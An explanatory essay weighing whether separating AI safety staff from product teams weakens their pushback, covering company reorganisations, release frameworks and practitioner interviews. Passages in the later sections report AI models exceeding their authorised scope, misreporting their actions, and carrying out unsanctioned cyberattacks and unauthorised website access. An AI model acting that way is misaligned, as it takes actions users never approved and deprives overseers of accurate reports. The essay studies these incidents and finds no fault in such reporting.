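# Does separating AI safety researchers from product teams weaken their ability to push back on irresponsible product decisions?

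## What separation means and what pushing back requires

An AI company's safety staff work to find, measure or reduce the harm its systems could do. They include researchers who study how models misbehave, evaluators who test models before release, and policy specialists who decide what a model should refuse. Product teams turn a trained model into a chat assistant or a coding tool and are responsible for its launch date and popularity. The two groups usually want the same things. But when an evaluator thinks a model needs another month and a product manager thinks it is ready, the evaluator's chances of changing the outcome depend partly on where in the company she works.

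People disagree about where safety researchers should sit. Some think that safety staff who are scattered through product teams and never talk to each other lose the ability to challenge a risky release together. Others think that a safety team separate from the product learns about problems late and has little means of fixing them. The disagreement matters more in late 2026 than it did a few years ago. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that staff at two leading developers were worried about releasing their own companies' next models. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) had already described elite researchers leading a revolt at their companies.

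### Three kinds of distance

A good deal of the disagreement comes from the word "separation", which covers at least three different things.

One form of separation is distance from the product team, meaning how much of the work the evaluator sees while it is going on. She might attend launch meetings and test the current version of the model, or she might get a three-week-old copy and a form to fill in. Distance can also affect the product team. Some of the product managers interviewed for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), mostly at larger and more specialised organisations, said they had not acted on responsible AI because they believed other teams were handling it. One of them was "just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". Interviews can't show how common this attitude is, but these suggest that having a separate safety team can make the people closest to the product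 less watchful.

Safety researchers can also be separated from safety staff in other teams. How separated they are depends on whether they share findings and worries with each other. Physical distance is a poor guide to this, because two evaluators on the same corridor may never learn that they are looking at the same fault, while two on different continents may talk every day.

The last is distance from the product manager's control. An employee's reporting line is the chain of managers who set her tasks, pay and promotion and hear her concerns. If the person who decides her bonus also has a launch date to meet, she has no such distance. Reporting to someone other than the product manager doesn't guarantee a neutral boss, though. When Google moved a roughly 90-person AI responsibility team from its DeepMind laboratory to global affairs, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global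 affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported internal concern that the team would lose some independence by working closer to the company's lobbyists.

Companies combine these distances in three common arrangements. A central safety team is a single unit with its own head, separate from the teams that build and ship products. Embedded staff sit in a product or model-development team and answer to its manager. In a mixed arrangement, safety staff work inside product teams, but a central safety function hires, assesses and pays them.

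| Arrangement | Distance from the product team | Distance from other safety staff | Distance from the product manager's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central safety team | Large, unless the team has a right to see the work and attend meetings | Small | Large |
| Embedded staff | Small | Large, unless someone keeps a common channel open | None |
| Mixed arrangement | Small | Fairly small, if the central function brings people together | Large for pay and promotion, smaller for daily tasks |

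These are tendencies, and the distinctions are less clear in real companies. A company can also change one distance without changing another, which is probably why insiders and outsiders sometimes describe the same reorganisation in incompatible ways. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had split its catastrophic-risk team by subject among existing teams, so that no single team had the whole picture. OpenAI answered that it had not disbanded the team and that the subject leads all report to its head of safety. Both accounts could be largely right, since a company can spread the work across teams while the leads still report to one person.

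### Five steps from a finding to a changed decision

Pushing back means trying to delay, change or stop a product decision from inside the company, usually the decision whether to release a model or feature to users. To succeed, someone has to notice a problem, combine that observation with what others know, raise the concern, win support, and get the decision changed.

In a hypothetical case, a company is two weeks from launching a new assistant. Its medical answers are sound in short conversations. An evaluator tries longer ones in which a user repeatedly complains that a blood thinner causes bruising. After about forty messages, the assistant sometimes agrees that the user can stop taking the drug, though stopping abruptly can lead to a stroke. She then runs 200 long medical conversations and gets dangerous advice in nine.

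She noticed the fault only because she tested long conversations. Many tests ask a model a single question and grade the answer, and a model with this fault can pass thousands of them. She would be more likely to think of testing long conversations if she had been in the meeting where the product team decided to let conversations run for days.

Nine failures in 200 could look like a problem specific to medicine. But suppose a colleague on the companionship feature has seen the assistant give in to users who repeat themselves, and someone on the coding tool has seen it forget its early instructions late in a session. Together, the three observations point to a general fault: the model's safety training becomes less effective as a conversation gets longer. That fault is far more serious than any one of the observations suggests, and it needs a different fix. If the three people never talk,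 nobody at the company will recognize it, even though the company has all the evidence.

Raising a concern is harder than it sounds. Researchers have to put the finding in writing, to someone with the power to act, in words that a busy reader can't mistake for a routine note. *Making the Right Thing* (2025), a paper on how companies choose which AI projects to pursue, draws on earlier research to warn that ethical concerns tend to come up informally and then give way to project constraints.

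A remark over lunch is easy to forget by the next planning meeting. Speaking up can also be risky for the speaker. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote in their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the firings had left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. The letter gives one side of a disputed dismissal, but the fear it describes could keep people from raising an objection, however good their evidence.

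Next the evaluator needs allies, such as an engineer who reproduces the failure and a doctor who can explain what it might do to a patient. Each additional ally makes it harder to dismiss the finding as one person's anxiety. People also differ in how many colleagues must speak up before they will join in, which is the idea behind threshold models of collective action.

Finally, somebody has to change the decision. Some safety staff have stop authority, the formal power to block a release until a condition is met. Most can only advise, and their success depends heavily on what they ask for. Rohin Shah, who leads the team at Google DeepMind working on the safety of future, more general AI, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, are the hardest thing to change, because one set of weights has to satisfy perhaps a hundred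 requirements at once. Filters outside the model are much easier to update. So with two weeks left, safety staff will probably fail if they ask for the model to be retrained, but they might succeed if they ask for a filter that catches long medical conversations, and for a delay to that feature if the filter doesn't work. Shah also warned that filters can't solve everything, and if the fault really is general, a medical filter will leave most of it in place.

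### The two arguments

The case for keeping safety staff together is that one employee is easy to overrule. A manager can tell a lone evaluator that her sample is small, that the launch date is fixed and that another team is surely looking into the problem, and she has no way of checking. If she works among twenty people who do the same job, she can find out within a day whether others have seen the fault. The group can agree on how serious it is and take a shared judgement to senior management, who can't dismiss it as one person's opinion or easily replace twenty specialists at once. Collective leverage is this added pressure that employees can exert by acting together, and it depends on trust they build before they need it. Korbak and his co-signatories similarly write that those closest to the risks must be able to work in "high-trust, high-bandwidth ways with each other", although they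 were defending an open culture, including work with outside organisations, rather than a particular organisation chart. The argument relies on combining warnings and winning support, and to a lesser degree on speaking up, since people are braver in company.

The case for putting safety staff inside product teams is that they can raise problems while these are still easy to fix. By the time a separate team reviews a finished model, the product team has made hundreds of choices that are hard to undo, and objecting amounts to demanding a delay. Someone who was there from the start can have the long-conversation test added in the first month, when fixing the fault takes a few days and nobody has to lose an argument. She also knows which change the engineers could make. Shah told Wiblin that his team has plenty of ideas and that the hard part is getting them into a product without damaging something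 else. He advises anyone who wants a change to spell out exactly what to do and why it won't harm the other requirements. He leads a dedicated safety team and was hardly arguing for abolishing such teams, but working closely with product staff ought to ease the difficulty he describes. This argument relies on noticing the problem and on getting the decision changed.

Some evidence for the second argument comes from outside AI safety. *Adopting Embedded AI Through an Innovation Team* (2026) studied a separate team that was developing AI features at a large Norwegian financial organisation, through 18 interviews and ten days of observation in each of two teams. Autonomy helped the separate team do its work but left it dependent on a permanent product team that sat elsewhere and had different priorities and a different schedule. The separate team was not objecting to anything, and a safety team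 bringing bad news would presumably find the handover harder still.

Both arguments can be right, because the first is against separating safety staff from each other and the second is against separating them from the product. Neither includes much about who sets the evaluator's pay. This matters especially for the second argument, because an embedded evaluator may see a fault before anyone else and still have strong reasons to keep quiet about it.

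A made-up example shows how the gains and losses can offset each other. Suppose the evaluator has a 70 per cent chance of getting through each of the five steps, provided she got through the one before. Her chance of changing the launch is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 per cent. If she moves into the product team, her chance of noticing the fault might rise to 95 per cent while her chance of connecting it with her colleagues' findings falls to 40 per cent. Her overall chance would then drop to 13 per cent. If the move also raised her chance at the final step to 95 per cent, because she now knows what to ask for, the overall chance would be about 18 per cent. Nobody has measured these probabilities at an AI company, and the real steps are surely less tidy. Still, whether "separation" weakens safety staff depends on which distance is growing and what happens to the others.

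### Disagreement about what is irresponsible

So far the evaluator has been right, but the product manager may have a reasonable case too. Suppose the assistant will handle ten million conversations a day, and one in 500, or 20,000, is a long medical one. At the evaluator's failure rate, about 900 of those would contain dangerous advice every day. The evaluator thinks this settles the matter. The manager replies that she wrote her test conversations to provoke the fault, so the real rate is probably much lower, and that nobody has run the same test on the assistant already in service. If the old one is worse, delaying its replacement by a month would give users worse advice for that month. Both are trying to protect users, and the sensible next step is to test the old model, which neither had thought of doing.

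People disagree in the same way about whole companies. David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned in October 2026. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) quotes his view that AI firms are not being "nearly careful enough" and reports OpenAI's reply that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he was criticizing "iterative deployment", in which a company releases systems and improves the safeguards as problems emerge. OpenAI regards this practice as a safety measure. It argues, in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, that developers learn how to make the next system safe by watching the current one in use. On Robinson's view, an employee who delays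 a launch is preventing harm, while OpenAI's argument implies that the delay may postpone lessons that would prevent greater harm.

Winning the argument also doesn't prove that an objection was sound. OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse, and in its statement it now cites that decision as an example of caution disproportionate to the model's apparent power. That verdict deserves some suspicion, because a company with products to sell has an interest in reaching it. Shah's example is harder to discount, because the people who changed their minds were worried about safety throughout. He told Wiblin that two or three years before their interview, people were fairly keen on adding more writing about AI alignment to models' training data, hoping the models would then help with alignment research. Opinion has since shifted towards filtering such writing out,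 partly because it might teach a misaligned model how to get around the safeguards. If safety staff had won a binding promise to include it, they would probably now be trying to get the promise withdrawn.

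## Where AI companies place safety staff and who decides a release

The largest AI companies have moved their safety staff, several of them more than once. Most say a move brings safety staff closer to the work or makes the company simpler to run. Critics mostly reply that the staff will find it harder to object. Both claims are hard to check because these companies rarely publish organisation charts, so most of what outsiders know comes from leaked memos, departing employees and short statements by press officers.

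### Microsoft and Meta in 2023

Until March 2023 Microsoft had two groups working on responsible AI. An Office of Responsible AI wrote rules for the whole company, and a smaller ethics and society team helped designers and engineers apply them to products. The smaller team had about 30 people in 2020. Microsoft cut it to about seven in October 2022 and laid off the rest the following March, as part of 10,000 job cuts. According to the newsletter Platformer, a vice president had told the team in 2022 that top executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers, and that responsibility work would shift towards individual product teams. Former members objected that the remaining office wrote principles but nobody was left to turn them into designs. Microsoft presented the change as moving the work into products, but it laid off the people who had been working with product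 staff.

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, moving most members to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. The company said it wanted them closer to core product development. Critics thought it was removing an obstacle to competing with OpenAI and Google. But Business Insider had reported earlier that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length before anyone adopted its proposals. A central team can be about as easy to ignore as a lone evaluator if nobody has to consider its advice.

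### OpenAI

OpenAI's reorganisations are the best documented. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. The company said it was integrating the members more deeply across its research. Leike wrote publicly that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. The team was still separate and had its own leaders during those months, so separation had not secured it enough computing power.

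In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised the company on how prepared it and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of the work people do). The team's head, Miles Brundage, left because he wanted to publish more freely, and OpenAI moved his colleagues to other teams. When he left, Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI.

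OpenAI disbanded a third group, Mission Alignment, in February 2026. Its six or seven members worked to keep employees and the public focused on the company's stated mission of making sure that such AI benefits everyone. OpenAI gave the group's head, Joshua Achiam, the new title of chief futurist, moved the others to different teams, and called the change routine for a fast-moving company. Some critics counted the group as another lost safety team, which seems a stretch because much of its work was explaining the mission rather than testing models. Its closure probably changed little about which models OpenAI released.

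OpenAI made a bigger change in July 2026, when it merged its safety teams into research. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) relays a Wired report that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. She took the new, broader title of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head while the company looked for a permanent one. Heidecke's responsibilities had included model alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities. By Stan's count, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

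OpenAI's researchers train the models, and its product teams build ChatGPT and other services around them. The merger therefore brought safety staff closer to training, but not necessarily closer to the launch meetings. Being closer to training could help a good deal, since faults are easier to fix early, while the model's weights can still be changed.

The drawback is in how the company settles disagreements. When a safety team wants to stop a training run and a research team wants to continue it, both now answer to Glaese. She can decide quickly, which is useful, but she can also decide without anyone more senior hearing about the dispute, and she is responsible for delivering research results as well as containing risks. Whether this weakens safety staff depends on her judgement and on whether they have another way to reach the people above her.

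The fate of OpenAI's Preparedness team a few weeks later is in dispute. OpenAI created the team in 2023 to deal with catastrophic risks. The first draft of its framework for these risks made the team responsible for research, evaluations, monitoring and forecasting, and for reporting regularly to a company-wide Safety Advisory Group. The team was also to gather recommendations from the other safety teams and run safety drills. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that the team was broken up at the end of July, and that the company's reason was to streamline before selling shares to the public. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, and critics objected mainly to the loss of a single overview.

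OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson told the website that published Constantin's article, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain.

This denial is more specific than most. It names the person responsible, and the website admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The three subjects are the ones that OpenAI's rules require it to track. If the description is right, the people assessing catastrophic risk still work under the head of safety rather than being scattered through product teams, no product manager sets their pay, and Jain can compare their findings.

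The Financial Times hasn't withdrawn its report, however, and the two sides agree that the subjects now belong to senior staff in existing teams. They disagree about whether a Preparedness team with its own head and staff still exists. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, listed a head of Preparedness separately from the head of safety systems. The spokesperson's statement mentioned three subject leaders and Jain but no head of Preparedness. Perhaps OpenAI removed a layer of management and kept everything else, which would probably matter less to an evaluator with a worrying result about biology than the headlines suggested.

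### Google

Google moved safety staff in the opposite direction, transferring its 90-person responsibility team to global affairs from DeepMind, the laboratory that develops the Gemini models. DIGITIMES reported in late August 2026 that the move would take place in early September, as part of a wider reorganisation. The 90 people are only part of the company's safety staff, since Google DeepMind also has a technical safety group led by Rohin Shah.

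Besides worrying about independence, staff feared that the team would become worse at spotting risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also raises concerns about access. Access affects the team's ability to spot risks, because a tester in another division can't ask to test a capability she has never heard of.

Within about two months, OpenAI brought safety staff closer to model development and Google moved some of its own further away. Critics made much the same complaint about both moves, that the staff would be less able to stand up to the rest of the company. The complaint can be right in both cases, because each move can make staff less independent of a different part of the company. OpenAI's safety staff now share a boss with the researchers whose models they assess. Google's responsibility staff gained distance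 from the laboratory's managers but came under an organisation whose job includes defending the company in public. A researcher there might find it easy to report that a model is dangerous but very hard to put that in a document that a regulator could read.

The loss of access is easier to judge, and the Google move looks worse on that point. That loss would matter much less if the team kept a firm right to test every model early.

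### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

Anthropic has mostly kept its safety staff in specialised central teams. One group studies alignment, others try to interpret what happens inside a model, and a safeguards team builds the filters and monitoring that catch misuse. Leike joined Anthropic from OpenAI in May 2024 to lead alignment research. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities such as hacking, was on the policy side of the company in 2025. This placement is a little like Google's new arrangement but caused no comparable outcry, perhaps because the team started there and nobody experienced it as a demotion.

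Having strong central safety teams evidently doesn't mean that employees and executives agree about the danger. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and the company presents safety as its reason for existing, but its staff were among the employees who told Mills that they feared their own company's unreleased models. Management sounded calmer when OpenAI slowed a release in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause.

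At Meta, the 2023 dispersal moved much of the responsibility work closer to the products. The company has since rebuilt its AI organisation around Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division announced in June 2025, and it is hard to tell from outside how much say safety staff have there. Changes to how Meta reviews new features across its apps are better documented. NPR reported in May 2025 that the company planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Meta said that human experts would still examine new and complicated cases, but under this plan the team that wants to launch would often be the one that has to recognise a case as new and complicated.

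xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, has had a small safety staff. In January 2026 CNN reported that three people who worked on safety there had announced their departures, around the time its chatbot Grok was producing sexualised images of real people without their consent. The company's risk policy of August 2025 provides for a designated "risk owner" for each major danger, such as cyberattacks. On paper this resembles OpenAI's arrangement of one leader per subject. But a risk owner with few colleagues can do little testing, and moving such a small staff nearer to the product or further away would hardly change that.

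### Who advises, who decides and who can overrule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides whether to release a model. It covers three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each, it defines two levels. A High model would make an existing route to severe harm considerably easier, and a Critical model could open an unprecedented one. OpenAI promises not to release a High model without sufficient safeguards. A Critical model needs them during development as well.

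Before a launch, OpenAI staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. If the model has reached a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways the harm could happen, the defence meant to stop each one, how well the defences work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend the launch, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose conditions. All its recommendations go to OpenAI's leadership, which can approve or reject them. An appendix defines leadership as the chief executive or a person he designates, and lets the board reverse a decision.

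OpenAI's safety staff therefore advise, and under the framework neither they nor the Safety Advisory Group can stop a release. OpenAI has described the group as a "cross-functional team of internal safety leaders", which means that its members also have regular jobs and managers outside it. A member can give independent advice in the group and still depend on a vice president for her budget.

The formal power to stop a launch is held at a higher level of the company. OpenAI announced a board-level Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, and said that September that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described the committee as overseeing major model releases. The committee's position became stronger when OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation, a company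 with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions in return for allowing the restructuring. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, considers the most important concession to be that directors may weigh only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions.

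An OpenAI evaluator has powerful allies on paper, but they are far removed from the evaluator's work. The board committee sees only what executives and advisers bring to it, so it can't stop a launch over a fault it never hears about. Its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press in late 2025 whether the committee had ever held back a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

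The other two leading developers divide the decision differently. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive decides jointly with a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for making sure the company follows the policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer, has held that role since 2024. Before a launch, they share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and elects some of its directors. Anthropic has since revised the policy. At Google DeepMind, under the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to release, for any model that has reached a dangerous capability level. The model becomes generally available only after a corporate governance body has found the case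 adequate.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, using reports from safety staff | Chief executive or his designate | The board, whose Safety and Security Committee can also delay a launch |
| Anthropic (policy of May 2025) | Staff who write the capability and safeguards reports, plus internal and outside reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board in the ordinary way; it and the Trust learn of a decision before launch |
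| Google DeepMind (frameworks of 2025) | Staff who write the safety case | A governance body such as its Responsibility and Safety Council | Not spelled out; presumably senior Google executives |

Anthropic comes closest to giving someone with a safety duty a share in the final decision, but that person is also a founder and senior research executive, so he is hardly independent. Google's council, which also includes executives, can in principle refuse a launch without first persuading a chief executive. No ordinary safety researcher at any of the three companies, whether embedded in a product team or on a central one, has a veto.

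The frameworks also cover a narrow range of harms. Bad medical advice, such as the assistant sometimes agreeing that a user can stop taking a blood thinner, isn't among OpenAI's three tracked dangers. The company defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework* is lower (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident), but nine bad answers in 200 test conversations still wouldn't meet it. OpenAI notes that its other safety work deals with lesser harms. For those, the evaluator has to rely on persuasion, so her place in the company probably matters more for everyday faults than for catastrophic ones.

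Even inside the tracked categories, the rules favour small requests. The advisory group has committed to making its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is close to Shah's advice to ask for changes that engineers can make, and it is sensible in most cases, but it might discourage an adviser who thinks that only cancelling the launch would be enough. The rules also allow OpenAI to loosen its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, the overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully and OpenAI stays more careful than the rival.

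Any OpenAI employee, even one on a distant team, can at least ask for a summary of a model's test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. Employees can also report a suspected breach of the rules.

A company can also change a voluntary framework while using it to decide on a release. In August 2026 OpenAI told Axios that it would release its Astra model more slowly than planned because the model might already be at the Critical level. The company was also rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. It had a decent case for doing so, since it was now observing dangers it had only guessed at before. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited the evidence about Astra and an incident in which the company's models had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.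 On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra anyway. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and states that the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release, and the company confirmed it the same day. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), relaying the Journal's account, researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing.

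*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the scope a user had authorised, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done during a task. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Jain explains that the model went beyond its instructions without checking back for further directions. Each fault makes the other worse. For example, a user who sees that an assistant has deleted files without permission can restore them, but if the assistant reports that it deleted nothing, she may not look until the backups are gone.

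OpenAI had compared the new model with the one already in service, a test that neither the evaluator nor the product manager in the medical example had thought to run. The result ruled out the manager's best argument, that a delay would leave users with something worse, at least on these two measures. The new model was probably still better at getting work done. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that it had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is much of what customers want from an AI agent, so the trait that made the model attractive to them may also have caused the unauthorised behaviour.

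It isn't publicly known who made the decision or whether the board committee took part. News reports attribute it to OpenAI, and Jain, as head of safety systems, explained it to the press. Under the framework, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designated would have had the final say if it covered the launch. But Jain's reasons were about deception and overstepping rather than a new capability threshold, although the framework treats such behaviour as evidence about whether safeguards are good enough. The company may instead have decided, outside any formal procedure, that the model wasn't fit to sell.

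It is also unclear which staff raised the concerns. Beaumont and CNA both attribute them to "researchers", which could mean Jain's safety staff or the people who had trained the model. If safety staff found the problem and persuaded reluctant developers, the case shows a central safety team with real influence. If the developers raised it themselves, it looks more like a benefit of keeping safety and research together.

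Some reports call the decision a delay and others a cancellation, and both descriptions are fair. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that OpenAI won't release this version but plans to use the same base model for later ones while it works on the faults. The decision set OpenAI back less than it might seem to, because the company kept most of what it had paid for and GPT-6 Astra was still on sale. It still had drawbacks, since OpenAI's annual developer conference opened the next day and some users were promising to switch to Anthropic.

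Sceptics suspected a publicity stunt, reasoning that a model too dangerous to release must be impressive. Jackson answers that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, as OpenAI must have noticed. He credits OpenAI for the decision but thinks governments should judge whether a model is safe enough, not the private firm that made it and has strong financial reasons to have the best model on the market. He also raises concerns about the behaviour of GPT-6 Astra, which was already public. On the day OpenAI shelved Astra's successor, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models.

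Still, somebody inside the company noticed a fault, raised it and got a launch called off shortly before it was due. This happened less than three months after the merger that critics expected to weaken safety staff. It is evidence against the critics' strongest claim, that safety staff who report to a research executive can't stop anything. A weaker version of the claim is still plausible, because nobody outside the company knows how many other concerns the same staff raised that summer or what became of them.

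OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a pilot in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure space on the company's premises. The protocols cover conversations with employees, the handling of disputes, conflicts of interest and the publication of results. Unlike OpenAI's own teams, the assessors work close to development but answer to other organisations. They do not decide releases, and the pilot began too late to have affected GPT-6.1 Astra.

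### What else changed at the same time

It is hard to tell from the timing of reorganisations and releases which arrangement produced more caution, because companies seldom change only their structure. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment after both of its leaders had resigned, so any later loss of influence could come from losing two famous scientists rather than from spreading out their staff. The safety merger coincided with Heidecke's departure. Microsoft closed its ethics and society team during mass layoffs and a rush to put OpenAI's models into its products. An executive who has decided to move faster might both reorganise the safety staff and overrule them more often, in which case her decision, rather than the new structure, would have caused the overruling.

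The effect of OpenAI's structure on its decisions in the summer of 2026 is especially hard to isolate, because so much else was happening. Within about three months the company replaced its head of safety, put safety and research under one vice president, reorganised or disbanded Preparedness, prepared to sell shares, dealt with the attack on Hugging Face and found that a model had reached the Critical level. In the week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without permission. Altman was publicly calling for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's president was about to attend a meeting on AI at the White House. Any safety team, wherever it sat in the company, would have found it easier than usual to win an argument that week.

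The company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. It had the same safety organisation both times, with hardly any change in structure, so structure can't explain the different decisions. The test results and the public mood are more likely explanations.

Comparing companies doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic and xAI differ in where they put safety staff, but also in who founded them, whom they hire, how many safety researchers they employ and what their customers expect. Outsiders also learn mostly about teams that close publicly and launches that are delayed. They are unlikely to hear about an embedded researcher who gets a dangerous behaviour trained out of a model early in its development.

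Better evidence probably exists inside the companies. OpenAI has committed to documenting the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and the reasons for them, so it could count how often leadership rejected the group's advice before and after July 2026. That count could still be misleading, because advisers who expect a refusal may stop making the requests most likely to be refused.

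## How working inside a product team gives influence

Safety staff who can only advise have to influence product decisions by persuading people or doing the work themselves. Both are easier from inside the product team.

Suppose the evaluator who found the bad advice about blood thinners had joined the assistant's team at the start. In the second week, the team discusses letting conversations run for days. She says that models often lose track of their instructions in long conversations, and suggests that the software repeat the safety instructions to the model every twenty messages. Nobody has built anything yet, so the change takes one engineer an afternoon. If she suggested it six months later, the team would also have to redo its tests of the assistant's speed and tone.

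Working in the team also lets her test her colleagues' objections. An engineer might say that repeating the instructions will make the assistant slow and preachy. The embedded evaluator can run the assistant with and without the repetition on the team's own tests, whereas a reviewer in another building has to take his word for it or insist without evidence. She might find that the delay is too small to notice but that he is right about the preachiness, and then shorten the instructions and try again. If everyone else is busy, she can write the change herself. Her colleagues will find it harder to justify rejecting working code than postponing a request.

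By launch, product staff have watched a safety researcher on their team fix things and drop objections that turned out to be wrong, so they have some grounds for believing her when she calls a fault serious. A stranger who arrives in the last week may be just as right, but they don't know whether he calls every fault serious.

### Arriving early

Interviews with people who do this work support the point about timing. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. They had to approach more than 150, because many were bound by confidentiality agreements or worried about their privacy. Interviewees had good experiences when a product team consulted them while it was still working out its idea, since their advice could change the product's direction. But teams often came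 to them after training a model and shortly before releasing it, when any change of course was rushed, if it was possible at all. One interviewee thought that most of the product teams' annoyance would disappear if the conversation started earlier.

This is evidence for getting involved early, but not necessarily for embedding. A central team with a firm right to attend planning meetings would get much of the same benefit, though it couldn't attend them all. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, and that a small team couldn't keep auditing all the company's products. If a company ships 300 features a quarter and each review takes one person two weeks, a central team of ten can review only about 65. The director also said that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed, although academics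 had repeatedly criticised its algorithms, including those in his part of the business, for racial bias.

People who want an early hearing often argue that it will save money. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations in late 2019, excluding anyone whose job was purely research. Some had told their managers that dealing with a risk before launch is far cheaper than dealing with it afterwards, when the company also faces injured users and bad publicity. More than half of the 26 worked alone on responsible AI, and 11 did it outside their official jobs. Even so, in several cases volunteers investigated possible bias in a model being prepared for release, and their findings led the company to set up a full-time team.

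### Winning colleagues over

Those volunteers had no authority over anyone, and neither did most of the other people in these studies. Several practitioners told Rakova and colleagues that their ability to resolve a conflict depended on how many people in the organisation trusted them. Some thought colleagues listened to them mainly because they were senior. One collected screenshots of an algorithm's worst results and shared them with the people whose support mattered.

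The people Ali and colleagues interviewed had similar habits. One, whom they call Dave, would find out who had the most influence on a product team and make sure that person was there when he presented his results. Another, Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers. She told them she was there to help them make a better product, a goal everyone could agree on.

Kate's approach is sensible and probably works for most faults, because most faults make a product worse. It works badly when the harmful feature is popular. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it. He never saw anyone produce evidence that strong while he was there.

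He also had three bosses in three months. This kind of trust is between particular people, so a reorganisation can quickly destroy it. A company that reshuffles its safety staff every year may get little of the benefit of embedding them in product teams.

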